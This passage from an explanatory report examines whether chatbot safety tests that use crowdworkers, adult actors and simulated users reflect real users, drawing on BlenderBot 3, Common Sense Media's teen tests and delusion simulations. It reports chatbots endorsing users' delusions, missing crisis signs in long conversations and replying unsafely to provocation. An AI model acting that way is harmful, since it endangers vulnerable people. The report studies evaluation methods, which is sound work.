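| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The same answers scored about two points lower when the evaluator knew the client was highly vulnerable. The results for financial advice were similar.

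The judge was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers didn't check its scores against those of human experts. It may have lowered its score whenever a profile listed many misfortunes, whether or not the answer made them worse. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain. Still, a human rater without the profile would lack the same information, such as the fact that the person asking about getting in shape was recovering from anorexia.

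A more representative panel would not solve this. Even a rater who has had anorexia can't tell from the question that the person asking has had it too. A rater with the same history who talks to the chatbot might react to the advice as the 17-year-old would, but only if she asks for herself instead of acting out a scenario about a healthy runner.

Users could help by describing their situation, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts by asking professionals which mattered most for safe advice and, separately, by asking users which they would be most likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped. With more facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. People may also disclose less in practice than they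 say they would, especially about an illness that embarrasses them.

An average score can hide worse advice to highly vulnerable users. If 70% of users had low vulnerability, 25% medium and 5% high, GPT-5's average health score would be 5.06, almost the same as the 5.1 it received without a profile. The test without a profile would be accurate for the average user, but the 5% with high vulnerability would still get advice that scored 3.

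### Short sessions and long use

In Xu and colleagues' 14-message conversations, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by 15% with each message, so they were about five times as high for the bot's last reply as for its first. If the first reply had a 5% chance of being unsafe, the last would have about a 22% chance. Xu and colleagues think workers were discovering the weaknesses of the particular bot they faced. A test that ended after two messages would have missed most of these failures. But these workers were trying to cause trouble, so the increase doesn't show that a chatbot becomes less safe during a long, ordinary conversation.

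Many real conversations are short too. Those in the Alexa Prize averaged 12 turns. But real users, unlike most testers, may come back hundreds of times. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is unsafe and failures occur independently. A tester who receives seven replies has a 0.7% chance of seeing an unsafe one, while a user who receives ten replies a day has a 97% chance of seeing at least one within a year.

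Opinions may also change with repeated use. In the Alexa Prize, people who had talked with a particular bot at least twice gave an average of 2.8 stars, compared with 3.0 for all users. The novelty may have worn off, or repeat users may have been more demanding from the start. Venkatesh and colleagues didn't report how each person's ratings changed over time, which would help show which explanation is right.

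Some risks take time to develop. In the experiment behind *Health Inquiry with AI*, participants answered questions about their dependency on the chatbot, but they had used it only while playing fictional characters. Their answers can suggest which style of reply makes people feel inclined to rely on a chatbot, but not whether somebody will stop calling friends after six months of nightly conversations. Kempermann and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT and Claude can now remember information from earlier conversations. A tester with a new account has no such history, so the test doesn't cover the chatbot as a long-term user experiences it.

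### The case for controlled tasks

Researchers who use artificial tasks usually know they are giving up some realism. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) describes a tension between experimental control and ecological validity, which is how closely a study resembles real life. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants in urban India judged screenshots of medical conversations instead of chatting themselves. The researchers wanted everyone to judge the same text, and they wanted to keep a chatbot that recommended too much medicine away from people who were making similar medical decisions.

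Standard tasks also make comparisons fairer, as Xu and colleagues' fixed dialogues did. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to teenagers in conversations about mental health, keeps the facts of each case constant. Clinicians wrote the cases, including what the chatbot needed to notice and what support the teenager had. The researchers then varied the teenager's behaviour, so that they could attribute a change in the chatbot's response to that behaviour rather than to a different problem.

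*SAFE-Teen* simulates teenagers, which avoids putting real ones at risk. Clinicians helped check whether the messages sounded realistic, but even a realistic-sounding simulated patient can disclose more than a real one would. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients show how large this difference can be, at least when GPT-4o plays adults with physical symptoms. Using a fixed case can therefore make a comparison fair, but the result may not reliably predict which chatbot would do better with real teenagers.

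Controlled tasks also reveal faults sooner. Suppose a fault appears in one ordinary conversation in 10,000. A developer would need to observe about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If testers who are trying to cause faults can trigger it in one conversation in 100, the developer needs only about 300. The developer can then fix the fault before release, whereas waiting for ordinary use to reveal it would expose several users first.

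Searching this way finds a fault faster but doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary use. The same 300 conversations would be just as likely to reveal a fault that affects one ordinary conversation in 1,000, or one that ordinary users never meet. The search is also more likely to find the faults the instructions describe. Xu and colleagues told workers to look for offensive replies, so the workers had no reason to check whether the bot's advice about a headache was sound.

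## Crowdworkers and users compared on the same chatbot

Developers seldom publish both crowdworkers' and organic users' opinions of the same chatbot, but Meta did for BlenderBot 3, a successor to the research chatbot that crowdworkers had tested in 2020. Meta released it on a public website in August 2022. Users could click a thumbs up or thumbs down beside any of the bot's messages, and a thumbs down brought up a list of possible reasons, such as the message being off topic, nonsensical or rude. Crowdworkers then read samples of these conversations and judged the same messages.

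These users were also a selected sample. Meta admitted only adults in the United States who accepted its terms, the bot worked only in English, and people could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Advertising brought in some of the first visitors. A banner warned them that the bot had faults, so many may have come to try a prototype rather than to get help.

### How the voting rule affects agreement

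Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, took messages from the smallest version of the bot that users had liked or disliked, and asked three crowdworkers to judge each one. They counted a message as disliked if any of the three workers disliked it, so agreeing with a user's like took all three workers and agreeing with a dislike took only one. The workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes, but because of the counting rule, this difference doesn't by itself show that they recognised users' complaints better than their approval.

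Suppose that each worker independently dislikes a message with probability d. The chance that at least one of three dislikes it is

1 − (1 − d)³.

If three workers vote independently, each must object to about 41% of the messages users disliked for 79% of those messages to draw at least one objection. For the messages users liked, 30% of which drew an objection, the figure is about 11%. A single worker would then agree with 89% of users' likes but only 41% of their dislikes, and a majority of three would agree with 97% and 36%. In practice some messages are plainly bad and others plainly fine, so workers' votes tend to coincide and the rule for combining them matters less. If the three always voted together, they would agree with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes under any rule.

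In the follow-up study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the website and used them to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. Three crowdworkers judged each message in a sample, and the study used their majority vote.

| User's reaction to the bot's message | Share that most crowdworkers called good |
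|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Disliked: other reason | 70.5% |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked: off topic | 38.4% |

When the reasons are weighted by how often users gave them, workers agreed with about 51% of the dislikes, compared with 90% of the likes. This reverses the 2022 order, and both figures fall between the two extremes calculated above. The later conversations involved a larger version of the bot and different users, so the voting rule may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who quotes the 79% as evidence that crowdworkers share users' objections should also mention that one objection out of three was enough.

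### Replies that users called inappropriate

Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, and for 45.8% of these, most crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with the message. This is the most important figure in the table for a safety test. Workers rated the other 54% as bad, but they could do so for any reason, including that the reply was off topic, so agreement that a reply was inappropriate could be lower than 54%. The users' flags were still informative, because workers rated as bad only 17.5% of the messages that users had not reacted to.

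Later data suggest that malice explains little of such disagreements, although Shuster and colleagues had wondered in 2022 whether adversarial users caused them. Some people give false feedback on purpose, and Meta's researchers developed ways to discount it. But in conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial, workers called 50% of the flagged messages good, compared with 44% in the rest. Under the strictest of their three definitions of an ordinary conversation, the two figures were 45.6% and 46.1%.

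One of the three workers could also have shared the user's objection and been outvoted. Or the user may have known something the workers didn't, such as a recent death in the family that made a joke hurtful. We can't tell from the figures how often either happened, or how often the user was unreasonable.

Users also didn't flag most of the replies that crowdworkers objected to. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of all the bot's messages inappropriate, but users flagged only about 0.1%. Only 31% of users gave any feedback, so the lack of a flag often meant that the person hadn't bothered to click. The crowdworkers' rate implies about 30,000 inappropriate messages among the bot's 2.76 million. Users can have flagged at most about 1,200 of these as inappropriate, or about 4%. A developer who relied on these flags alone would miss nearly everything that crowdworkers would have caught.

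### Ordinary and adversarial conversations

Xu and colleagues estimate that about 30% of participants either tried to trick the bot or sent it toxic messages. They called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so a single flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages. They admit that this split is relatively arbitrary. It puts 26% of conversations in the adversarial group, but the share rises to 42% with a 2% threshold and 47% with a 1% threshold.

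Crowdworkers judged 0.59% of the bot's messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. (One passage in the paper gives the second figure as 2.2%.) If a is the share of the bot's messages that fall in adversarial conversations, the overall rate is

(1 − a) × 0.59% + a × 2.4%.

| Share of messages in adversarial conversations | Overall inappropriate rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59% |
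| 10% | 0.77% |
| 29% (the public website) | 1.11% |
| 50% | 1.50% |
| 100% | 2.40% |

The result for the website matches the 1.1% that workers found across all conversations. A panel of polite testers would have estimated about half the true rate, and a panel that behaved like the adversarial users would have estimated more than twice the true rate, even if each panel rated its own conversations accurately.

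These rates depend on few cases. Crowdworkers seem to have judged about 6,200 bot messages for this comparison, which implies roughly 26 inappropriate ones in standard conversations and 43 in adversarial ones. Chance could easily move the 0.59% to 0.4% or 0.8%, but it could not plausibly explain the whole gap between the two groups.

Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the bot's unsafe messages came in response to adversarial users. By their main definition, this is true by only a modest margin. Multiplying each rate by the number of messages gives about 11,600 inappropriate messages in standard conversations and 19,200 in adversarial ones, so 38% went to people who apparently weren't trying to provoke the bot. With the 1% threshold, that share falls to about 9%, mainly because many more conversations count as adversarial.

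This difference did not show up in users' own flags, which marked 0.099% of the bot's messages as inappropriate in standard conversations and 0.104% in adversarial ones. Someone who deliberately goads a bot into an insult has little reason to complain about it. Adversarial users gave less feedback of nearly every other kind, so complaints about inappropriate replies made up a larger share of their dislikes (about 6%, against 4% for other users).

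The mix of conversations can also change while the chatbot stays the same. Before the public launch, Meta ran a small advertising campaign to assess the system. Xu and colleagues report that the visitors from this campaign had far fewer adversarial conversations than later visitors and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta itself. After the launch, news stories and social media posts brought in visitors, and many conversations turned to these subjects.

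The figures from 2022 fit this account less well. Crowdworkers then judged 31% of the early users' messages bad and 42% of those bad messages rude or inappropriate. That is about 13% of all messages, compared with 10.3% in the later data. If the 2022 figures describe the same early visitors, those people may have been less interested in politics than later users but no more polite.

### Which model each group preferred

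The website also allowed a comparison of crowdworkers' and users' rankings. Crowdworkers judged replies from BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x to messages from 213 past conversations, while users talked live with one model or the other in a further 957 conversations.

| Share of the bot's messages | Workers: BlenderBot 3 | Workers: 3x | Users: BlenderBot 3 | Users: 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, or liked | 85.3% | 94.4% | 2.12% | 3.47% |
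| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 2.5% | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.26% |

Both groups preferred the new model overall and rated it inappropriate less often. This agreement fits the earlier argument that a biased sample distorts a comparison between models less than it distorts the rates themselves. Those rates differ enormously between the groups because workers had to judge every message, while users could ignore the buttons. But users complained more often about the new model than the old one that it was nonsensical or repetitive, while workers saw improvement in both.

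The agreement on safety is encouraging but weak. If the 957 conversations were of average length and divided evenly between the models, the users' figures for inappropriate replies correspond to about nine complaints about one model and four about the other. The workers' test left out the hostile exchanges in which the bot most often went wrong, because Xu and colleagues chose only conversations whose earlier messages were safe.

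An earlier comparison of the largest and smallest versions of BlenderBot 3 was less reassuring, because users flagged the largest as rude four times as often (0.16% of messages against 0.04%). Yet crowdworkers who chatted with both versions scored the largest slightly higher (4.45 against 4.27), and users liked more of its messages. On a benchmark of fixed dialogues, automated tools also flagged its replies less often in three of four settings, the exception being dialogues that were both adversarial and unsafe.

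Those percentages amount to about 15 messages and 6, a larger gap than chance alone would usually produce. However, Shuster and colleagues collected the two sets at different times and warn that they may not be comparable. A few more provocative visitors in the second period could have produced the whole gap. To rule this out, a developer would have to assign users to models at random over the same period.

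### What the safety filter missed

Like the protected bots of 2020, BlenderBot 3 had a safety classifier and changed the subject when the classifier flagged a reply. Xu and colleagues tested this classifier on messages from the website, retrained it after adding conversations from the website to its training data, and tested it again. The scores below are F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

| Test data | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
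|---|---|---|
| Conversations from the public website | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Crowdworkers' adversarial dialogues from 2020 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Comments from Wikipedia | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Crowdworkers' messages, adversarial set | 86.2 | 78.7 |
| Crowdworkers' messages, standard set | 93.6 | 93.8 |

A filter that scored between 80 and 94 on the older data scored only 51 on the website's conversations. At first, this looks like the strongest evidence in the two BlenderBot studies that crowdworkers are poor substitutes for users. Xu and colleagues conclude from it that organic users "can have very different distributions to crowdworkers".

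The old classifier had already filtered the live system, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. It would therefore have scored badly on the replies that remained even if users and crowdworkers had behaved identically.

How much of the drop this filtering explains depends on the share of unsafe messages in the test that were bot replies the classifier had already missed. The classifier also checked users' messages, but flagging one changed only the bot's answer and left the user's message in the record. Suppose the classifier normally catches 85% of unsafe messages and 85% of its flags are correct, for an F1 of 85. If half of the unsafe messages in the test are bot replies it has already missed, it can catch only 42.5% of the total, and its F1 falls to about 57. If such replies are a tenth of the unsafe messages, its F1 falls to about 80. The filtering could therefore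 explain most of the drop from the older scores to 51.4, or little of it.

The result still shows that the filter's mistakes had a pattern. If they had been random, no amount of retraining could have raised the score to 98.4. The unsafe messages from the website had something in common that the old training data had not taught the classifier to recognise. (A score of 98.4 is surprisingly high for judgements on which people so often disagree, so the test may have consisted mainly of clear cases.)

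The improvement did not show up on the older tests either. On three of them, the two classifiers scored less than half a point apart, and on the fourth the retrained one scored 7.5 points lower. A developer with only these four tests would have had some reason to keep the old classifier. Xu and colleagues describe safety on the standard public datasets as unaffected, which overlooks the fourth result. The drop may mean that learning from users made the classifier worse at recognising crowdworkers' tricks, or only that scores vary between training runs.

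A fairer test would start with a random sample of the bot's draft replies, including those the filter blocked. People would label every draft in the sample, and both classifiers would judge them all. If the old classifier still did much worse on drafts written for users than on drafts written for crowdworkers, the filtering could not explain the gap.

Xu and colleagues also compared the two groups as sources of labels by training a program to predict whether people would call a message good. The program was right 80.7% of the time when trained on about 79,000 thumbs up and thumbs down from users, and 82.5% of the time when trained on only 1,931 crowdworker judgements. But crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test, which favoured the program trained on crowdworker judgements. The experiment therefore shows that users' clicks are a poor guide to what crowdworkers think, but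 not which group's labels better predict what users think.

### Players and paid workers in a fantasy game

Before BlenderBot 3, Facebook's researchers had compared players with paid workers in LIGHT, a text game set in a medieval fantasy world. Each person plays a character, such as a thief or a queen, and talks with another. For *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020), the researchers put the game online for free, with chatbots as the other characters, and advertised it. More than 13,000 people played. For an earlier dataset, 1,052 Mechanical Turk workers had held conversations in the same fantasy world.

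The players wrote shorter messages than the workers, averaging 12 words to the workers' 18, and sought more drama. They used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "kills" 4.9 times as often, but also "hug" 3.7 times and "smiles" 12.9 times as often. They used the abbreviation "ur" 93 times as often. Workers wrote about twice as often about peasants, fields and crops. A safety filter trained on the workers' conversations would have few examples of slang or violence, and might misjudge both. The difference isn't entirely due to pay, however, because players were talking to bots and the game awarded them points for staying in character.

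The same gap appeared when models had to pick the correct next line of a conversation from 20 candidates. A model trained on the workers' conversations was right 87.1% of the time on other conversations by workers and 81.6% on conversations by players. After training on players' conversations as well, it reached 87.7% on workers' conversations and 87.6% on players'. When Shuster and colleagues compared equal amounts of the two kinds of training data, players' conversations gave the better result on players (83.6% against 80.6%), so the gain did not come only from having more data.

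In one part of the study, both groups talked with the same two chatbots. After each short dialogue, players could keep playing or leave. They kept playing 73.6% of the time after talking to a small model and 70.6% after talking to one about seven times larger. The difference was similar across several variants of the models, averaging 3.2 percentage points, so it was probably not due to chance. The researchers had expected the larger model to do better and asked crowdworkers to find out what was wrong.

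The workers gave the two models almost the same overall score, 3.67 for the small one and 3.69 for the large one. They found that the large model contradicted itself and strayed off topic less often, but they marked its messages as repetitive or boring more than twice as often, at 5.3% against 2.1%. Shuster and colleagues think this is why players left.

Here the crowdworkers found the probable cause of the problem, but only because they were asked specifically about boredom. The problem did not show up in their overall scores, even though they were rating how much fun they had. Those scores came from only about 90 conversations per model, so they could easily have missed a small difference. Workers also had to complete all 12 turns, whereas a bored player could leave. Paid testers in a safety test may likewise stay through replies that would drive a user away.

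### Simulated users and other groups of users

*ChatBench* (2025) measures how well people answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios, both alone and with a chatbot's help. In the study, 650 paid workers from Prolific acted as users of GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Because all the participants were paid, the results don't show how paid workers differ from a deployed chatbot's users.

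Simulated users, programs that write the human side of a conversation, are a cheaper substitute for crowdworkers. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares them with real users and finds that they are easier for chatbots to deal with. Real users most often wanted information or a piece of writing, while simulated users frequently asked how to do something or wanted information analysed. The simulated users were also more easily satisfied, often expressed joy and gave much more positive feedback. A test that relies on them will therefore rarely show how a chatbot treats somebody who is annoyed with it.

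One simulator, UserLM, generally came closer to real behaviour because its developers trained it on messages from real users. A simulator trained this way presumably also copies the habits of the users who wrote those messages, and habits vary between services. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot with those in WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It warns that, because the two groups differ, tools built from WildChat may not work for the average chatbot user. Some findings held for both groups, including that people tend to stick to their habits when they use a chatbot.

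## Users whom the samples leave out

Meta admitted only American adults to BlenderBot 3's website, and the bot worked only in English. The conversations therefore can't show how it would have treated someone writing in Spanish, or a 15-year-old, unless a child lied about their age. Both are coverage gaps, meaning that the sample includes nobody from the group.

Reweighting, which statisticians call post-stratification, multiplies each group's results by q_g / p_g, its share of the audience divided by its share of the sample. If p_g is zero, there are no results to multiply. A statistician could use results from a similar group, such as 18-year-olds in place of 16-year-olds, but couldn't check from the sample whether the two groups are alike.

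Without such an assumption, the test gives only a range. If the missing group makes up a share q of the audience and the unsafe rate for everyone else is r, the audience's rate lies between

(1 − q) · r and (1 − q) · r + q.

Suppose r is 2%. If half of the audience writes in untested languages, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. If the missing group is 0.15% of the audience, the range is 2.00% to 2.15%. Leaving out a small group therefore has little effect on the average, but the test doesn't measure how safe the chatbot is for that group.

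### The arithmetic of rare groups

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, of ChatGPT users active in a given week, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group.

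If a developer draws n people at random from the users, the chance that none belongs to a group with share q is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a group makes up 0.15% of the population being sampled (q = 0.0015), a random sample of 300 people has about a 64% chance of including no one from that group. For a 95% chance of including at least one member, the developer needs about 2,000 people, or roughly 3/q.

One member of a group is too few to test whether a chatbot is safe for that group. If the chatbot gives an unsafe reply to one member in 20, the developer needs conversations with 59 members for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply.

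| Group | Share of users | Chance that a panel of 300 has none | Panel needed for a 95% chance of one | Panel that contains 59 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 64% | 2,000 | 39,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 81% | 4,300 | 84,000 |
| Signs of suicidal planning, in a language used by 5% of users | 0.0075% | 98% | 40,000 | 790,000 |

The last row is hypothetical and assumes that speakers of the language are as likely as other users to be suicidal. Bean and colleagues' medical study was large, with 1,298 participants, but a random sample of that many ChatGPT users would still have a 14% chance of including nobody from the first group.

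Even these figures are optimistic, because OpenAI counts anyone who shows the signs at any time in a week, whereas a tester may take part for half an hour. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 180 messages, equal to the number of dialogues in Xu and colleagues' safety test, would contain no such message 91% of the time.

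OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If 0.15% of users actually show such signs, the detector will flag about 0.23% of users, and more than four in ten of its flags will be wrong.

A small share of ChatGPT's users is still many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the estimates to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT gave an unsafe reply to 1% of the 1.2 million, 12,000 people a week would be affected, but the share of all users who received an unsafe reply would rise by only 0.0015 percentage points.

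### Screening and companion chatbots

Real panels usually include fewer vulnerable people than random ones would, because researchers deliberately screen them out. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use companion chatbots, which play a lasting character and offer emotional or social company. The researchers required participants to be adults, live in Australia and speak fluent English, and excluded anyone who was experiencing a serious mental-health condition or undergoing psychiatric treatment.

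Many vulnerable people still took part. The researchers used a computer program to group the 102 participants in their main study by questionnaire scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety, and 45 of them (44%) fell into groups with raised scores. The largest of these groups, with 23 people, scored high on all three. The groups are not diagnoses. Screening like this can leave many people with symptoms in a sample while removing those in the most danger.

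Participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week with characters modelled on those of the companion service Character.AI, then stopped for a week. An automated filter, with human checks, flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthy group and 6% to 12% in the vulnerable groups. Most flags were for violence or harassment, including role-played fights. Counting only flagged exchanges would therefore make the healthy participants appear to be at the greatest risk.

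Deng and colleagues also report that depression scores in one vulnerable group fell during the week of chatting and rose again afterwards. The group had only ten members, and the p-value reported for the rise doesn't match its test statistic. The paper gives a statistic of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.04, but that statistic would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29, which chance could easily produce. A study of people chatting for ten minutes a day for a week also can't show what happens to somebody who talks to a companion for hours every night.

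People who don't use companion chatbots may also be poor judges of them. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 conversations between users and chatbots. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion, for example by claiming feelings or calling the user "darling". The researchers showed the conversations to 628 people in the United States and then to 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria. In both studies, raters liked the chatbots slightly less when they behaved like companions, by 0.08 and 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

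The raters read other people's conversations, and Anthis and colleagues caution that direct users may react differently. Someone who has chosen a companion chatbot may enjoy the behaviour these raters disliked. A developer who relied on the raters could conclude that this behaviour has little appeal, and so underestimate how attached some users will become.

The raters also judged the chatbots more natural in the simulated conversations than in 70 real ones. The difference came mainly from 39 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted online. If real companion chats seem unnatural to outsiders, outsiders' approval is weak evidence that a simulated chat is realistic.

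### Adults posing as teenagers

Crowdworkers are adults, so testing how a chatbot treats children usually means having adults pretend to be children. Common Sense Media, an American research and advocacy group focused on children and technology, did this with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab. Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, reports that the testing took four months.

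For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), testers used teen accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. They tested Claude without teen protections because its terms exclude users under 18. The scenarios covered 13 mental health conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. In some tests, a tester posing as a teenager described a problem clearly in one message. In others, the symptoms emerged gradually over a long conversation.

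The chatbots often responded well to single messages but did much worse in long conversations, where they missed warning signs and drifted into side issues. A test using only single messages would have missed these failures.

OpenAI had given a more favourable account a few weeks earlier, estimating that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. Both accounts could be right. OpenAI illustrated its result with conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and Common Sense Media agreed that chatbots had improved at handling explicit statements about these subjects. It mainly criticised how they handled other conditions and less direct signs.

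Common Sense Media later tested more specialised products. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) found that five AI therapy apps were frequently no safer than general chatbots, based on more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps. Then, in October 2026, the group gave an "Unacceptable Risk" rating to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features that OpenAI launched that August for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17.

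Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. 390 of the prompts were about mental health, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of those 390 called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to the 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
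|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If each prompt ran once in each period, the drop in hotline referrals is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the drop from 77% to 74% is not. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the new teen settings may not have caused either change.

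### The dispute over alerts to parents

If parents link their account to their child's, OpenAI offers to alert them when it detects signs that the child is in serious danger. To test this, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen linked accounts with no chat history. Testers played four teenagers, including a 14-year-old asking for help to plan her suicide and a 16-year-old hiding her purging. They stayed in these roles for between five minutes and an hour, and no alert arrived within OpenAI's target of one hour.

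In the wider testing, two accounts that had received hundreds of prompts did produce two alerts each. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave another explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this to a help page. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also blamed a possible technical problem, and that employees review flagged messages before the company notifies a parent.

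According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the testers replied that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched. That doesn't answer the objection, because a fully launched feature can still take three hours to start working on a newly linked account.

Common Sense Media's better reply is that some of its test accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert, though it doesn't say how many. If there were several, the delay can't explain the result, but a technical problem still could.

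The theory about account history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had probably been both linked longer and used more, so the test can't separate the two effects. Common Sense Media also dates one of the later alerts to August 28, only three days after its second round of testing began. Testers could check the theory by linking a new account, waiting a day and then disclosing a crisis in its first conversation.

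Both sides have interests in the outcome. Engadget reports that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the Common Sense Media institute that ran the tests. The Los Angeles Times reports that Common Sense Media sponsored, and OpenAI endorsed, a California law that will require crisis referrals and parental alerts.

The dispute shows that adults posing as teenagers can also be unrepresentative. A real teenager's account has usually been linked for more than three hours when a crisis begins, and contains months of homework questions and jokes. The test accounts were all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many had no history, while others received far more prompts about illness than almost any teenager would write. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row.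 But an average is a poor guide to how long a suicidal teenager talks.

Having adults pose as teenagers is especially unreliable when the system under test tries to recognise teenagers. OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals that include conversation topics and times of use. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never switched those accounts to the teen version. The testers' adult habits might have skewed the age estimate, but this explanation is weaker for the chats in which a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged that age.

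### Simulated delusion and distress

Language models can also simulate the missing users. For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 fictional people using features of 40 publicly reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced somebody's delusions. These people held beliefs such as that the chatbot was conscious or that they had received a divine mission. Across 4,200 conversations, one language model wrote their messages, six others replied and another scored the replies.

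Each fictional person appeared in two versions of the conversation. In both, the person became more distressed and eventually mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming others, but only one included the delusion. Any consistent difference between the replies should therefore come from the delusion rather than the distress.

During the dangerous final phase, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed the user to help in 37.2% of its replies when the user had no delusion, but in only 8.3% when the user had one. The model could still recognise distress when asked, so the problem was that it didn't act on it. Three of the four open models endorsed the delusion to some degree in more than half of their replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5%, and both offered help more often when the user was delusional.

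As a simple fix, Aquilina and colleagues then had the open models assess the user's distress before replying. When the user had no delusion, this multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36. When the user had one, the paper's estimates imply a factor of 0.36 × 2.69, or about 0.97, which is almost no benefit. A developer who tested the fix only on distressed people without delusions would have concluded that it worked for everyone in distress.

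Two raters with clinical training checked a sample of the simulated messages. Their ratings matched the intended level of distress well and the intended presence or absence of a delusion moderately well. But Aquilina and colleagues say the messages are more stylised than real ones and don't reflect the cultural, linguistic and demographic variety of people who seek support from chatbots. The conversations lasted 16 turns, far fewer than in many of the published cases. Those cases had reached the news or the courts, or the people involved had described them publicly, so they may be more dramatic than most.

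The simulations therefore show that some models can fail in this way, but not how often they do so with real people. They could understate or overstate that rate. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients got better results from chatbots than people did, but a simulated person who never drops a delusion might be harder to handle than a real one who sometimes doubts it.

OpenAI's own tests have a similar limit because they deliberately use conversations likely to cause failures. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI says the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people wouldn't give the number harmed each week.

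### Why researchers don't recruit people in crisis

A direct test would pay suicidal people to talk to the chatbot. But a person in crisis may be unable to weigh the risks of taking part, and the payment could persuade someone who would otherwise refuse. The researchers would also be exposing that person to a chatbot whose safety they are still testing.

If a chatbot gives one suicidal person in 100 a dangerous reply, researchers need about 300 suicidal participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply, and on average three participants would receive one. Researchers who watched the conversations could step in, as they surely should, but the test would then no longer show what happens to someone who uses the chatbot alone.

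Critics of this caution can argue that excluding these people shifts the risk to those who use the chatbot after release, who never agreed to be part of a test and may have nobody watching over them. This is a strong argument against treating an untested product as safe, but it doesn't justify testing on people in crisis when simulations and actors can find many of the same faults first. Aquilina and colleagues found serious failures without involving real users.

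### Languages that nobody tested

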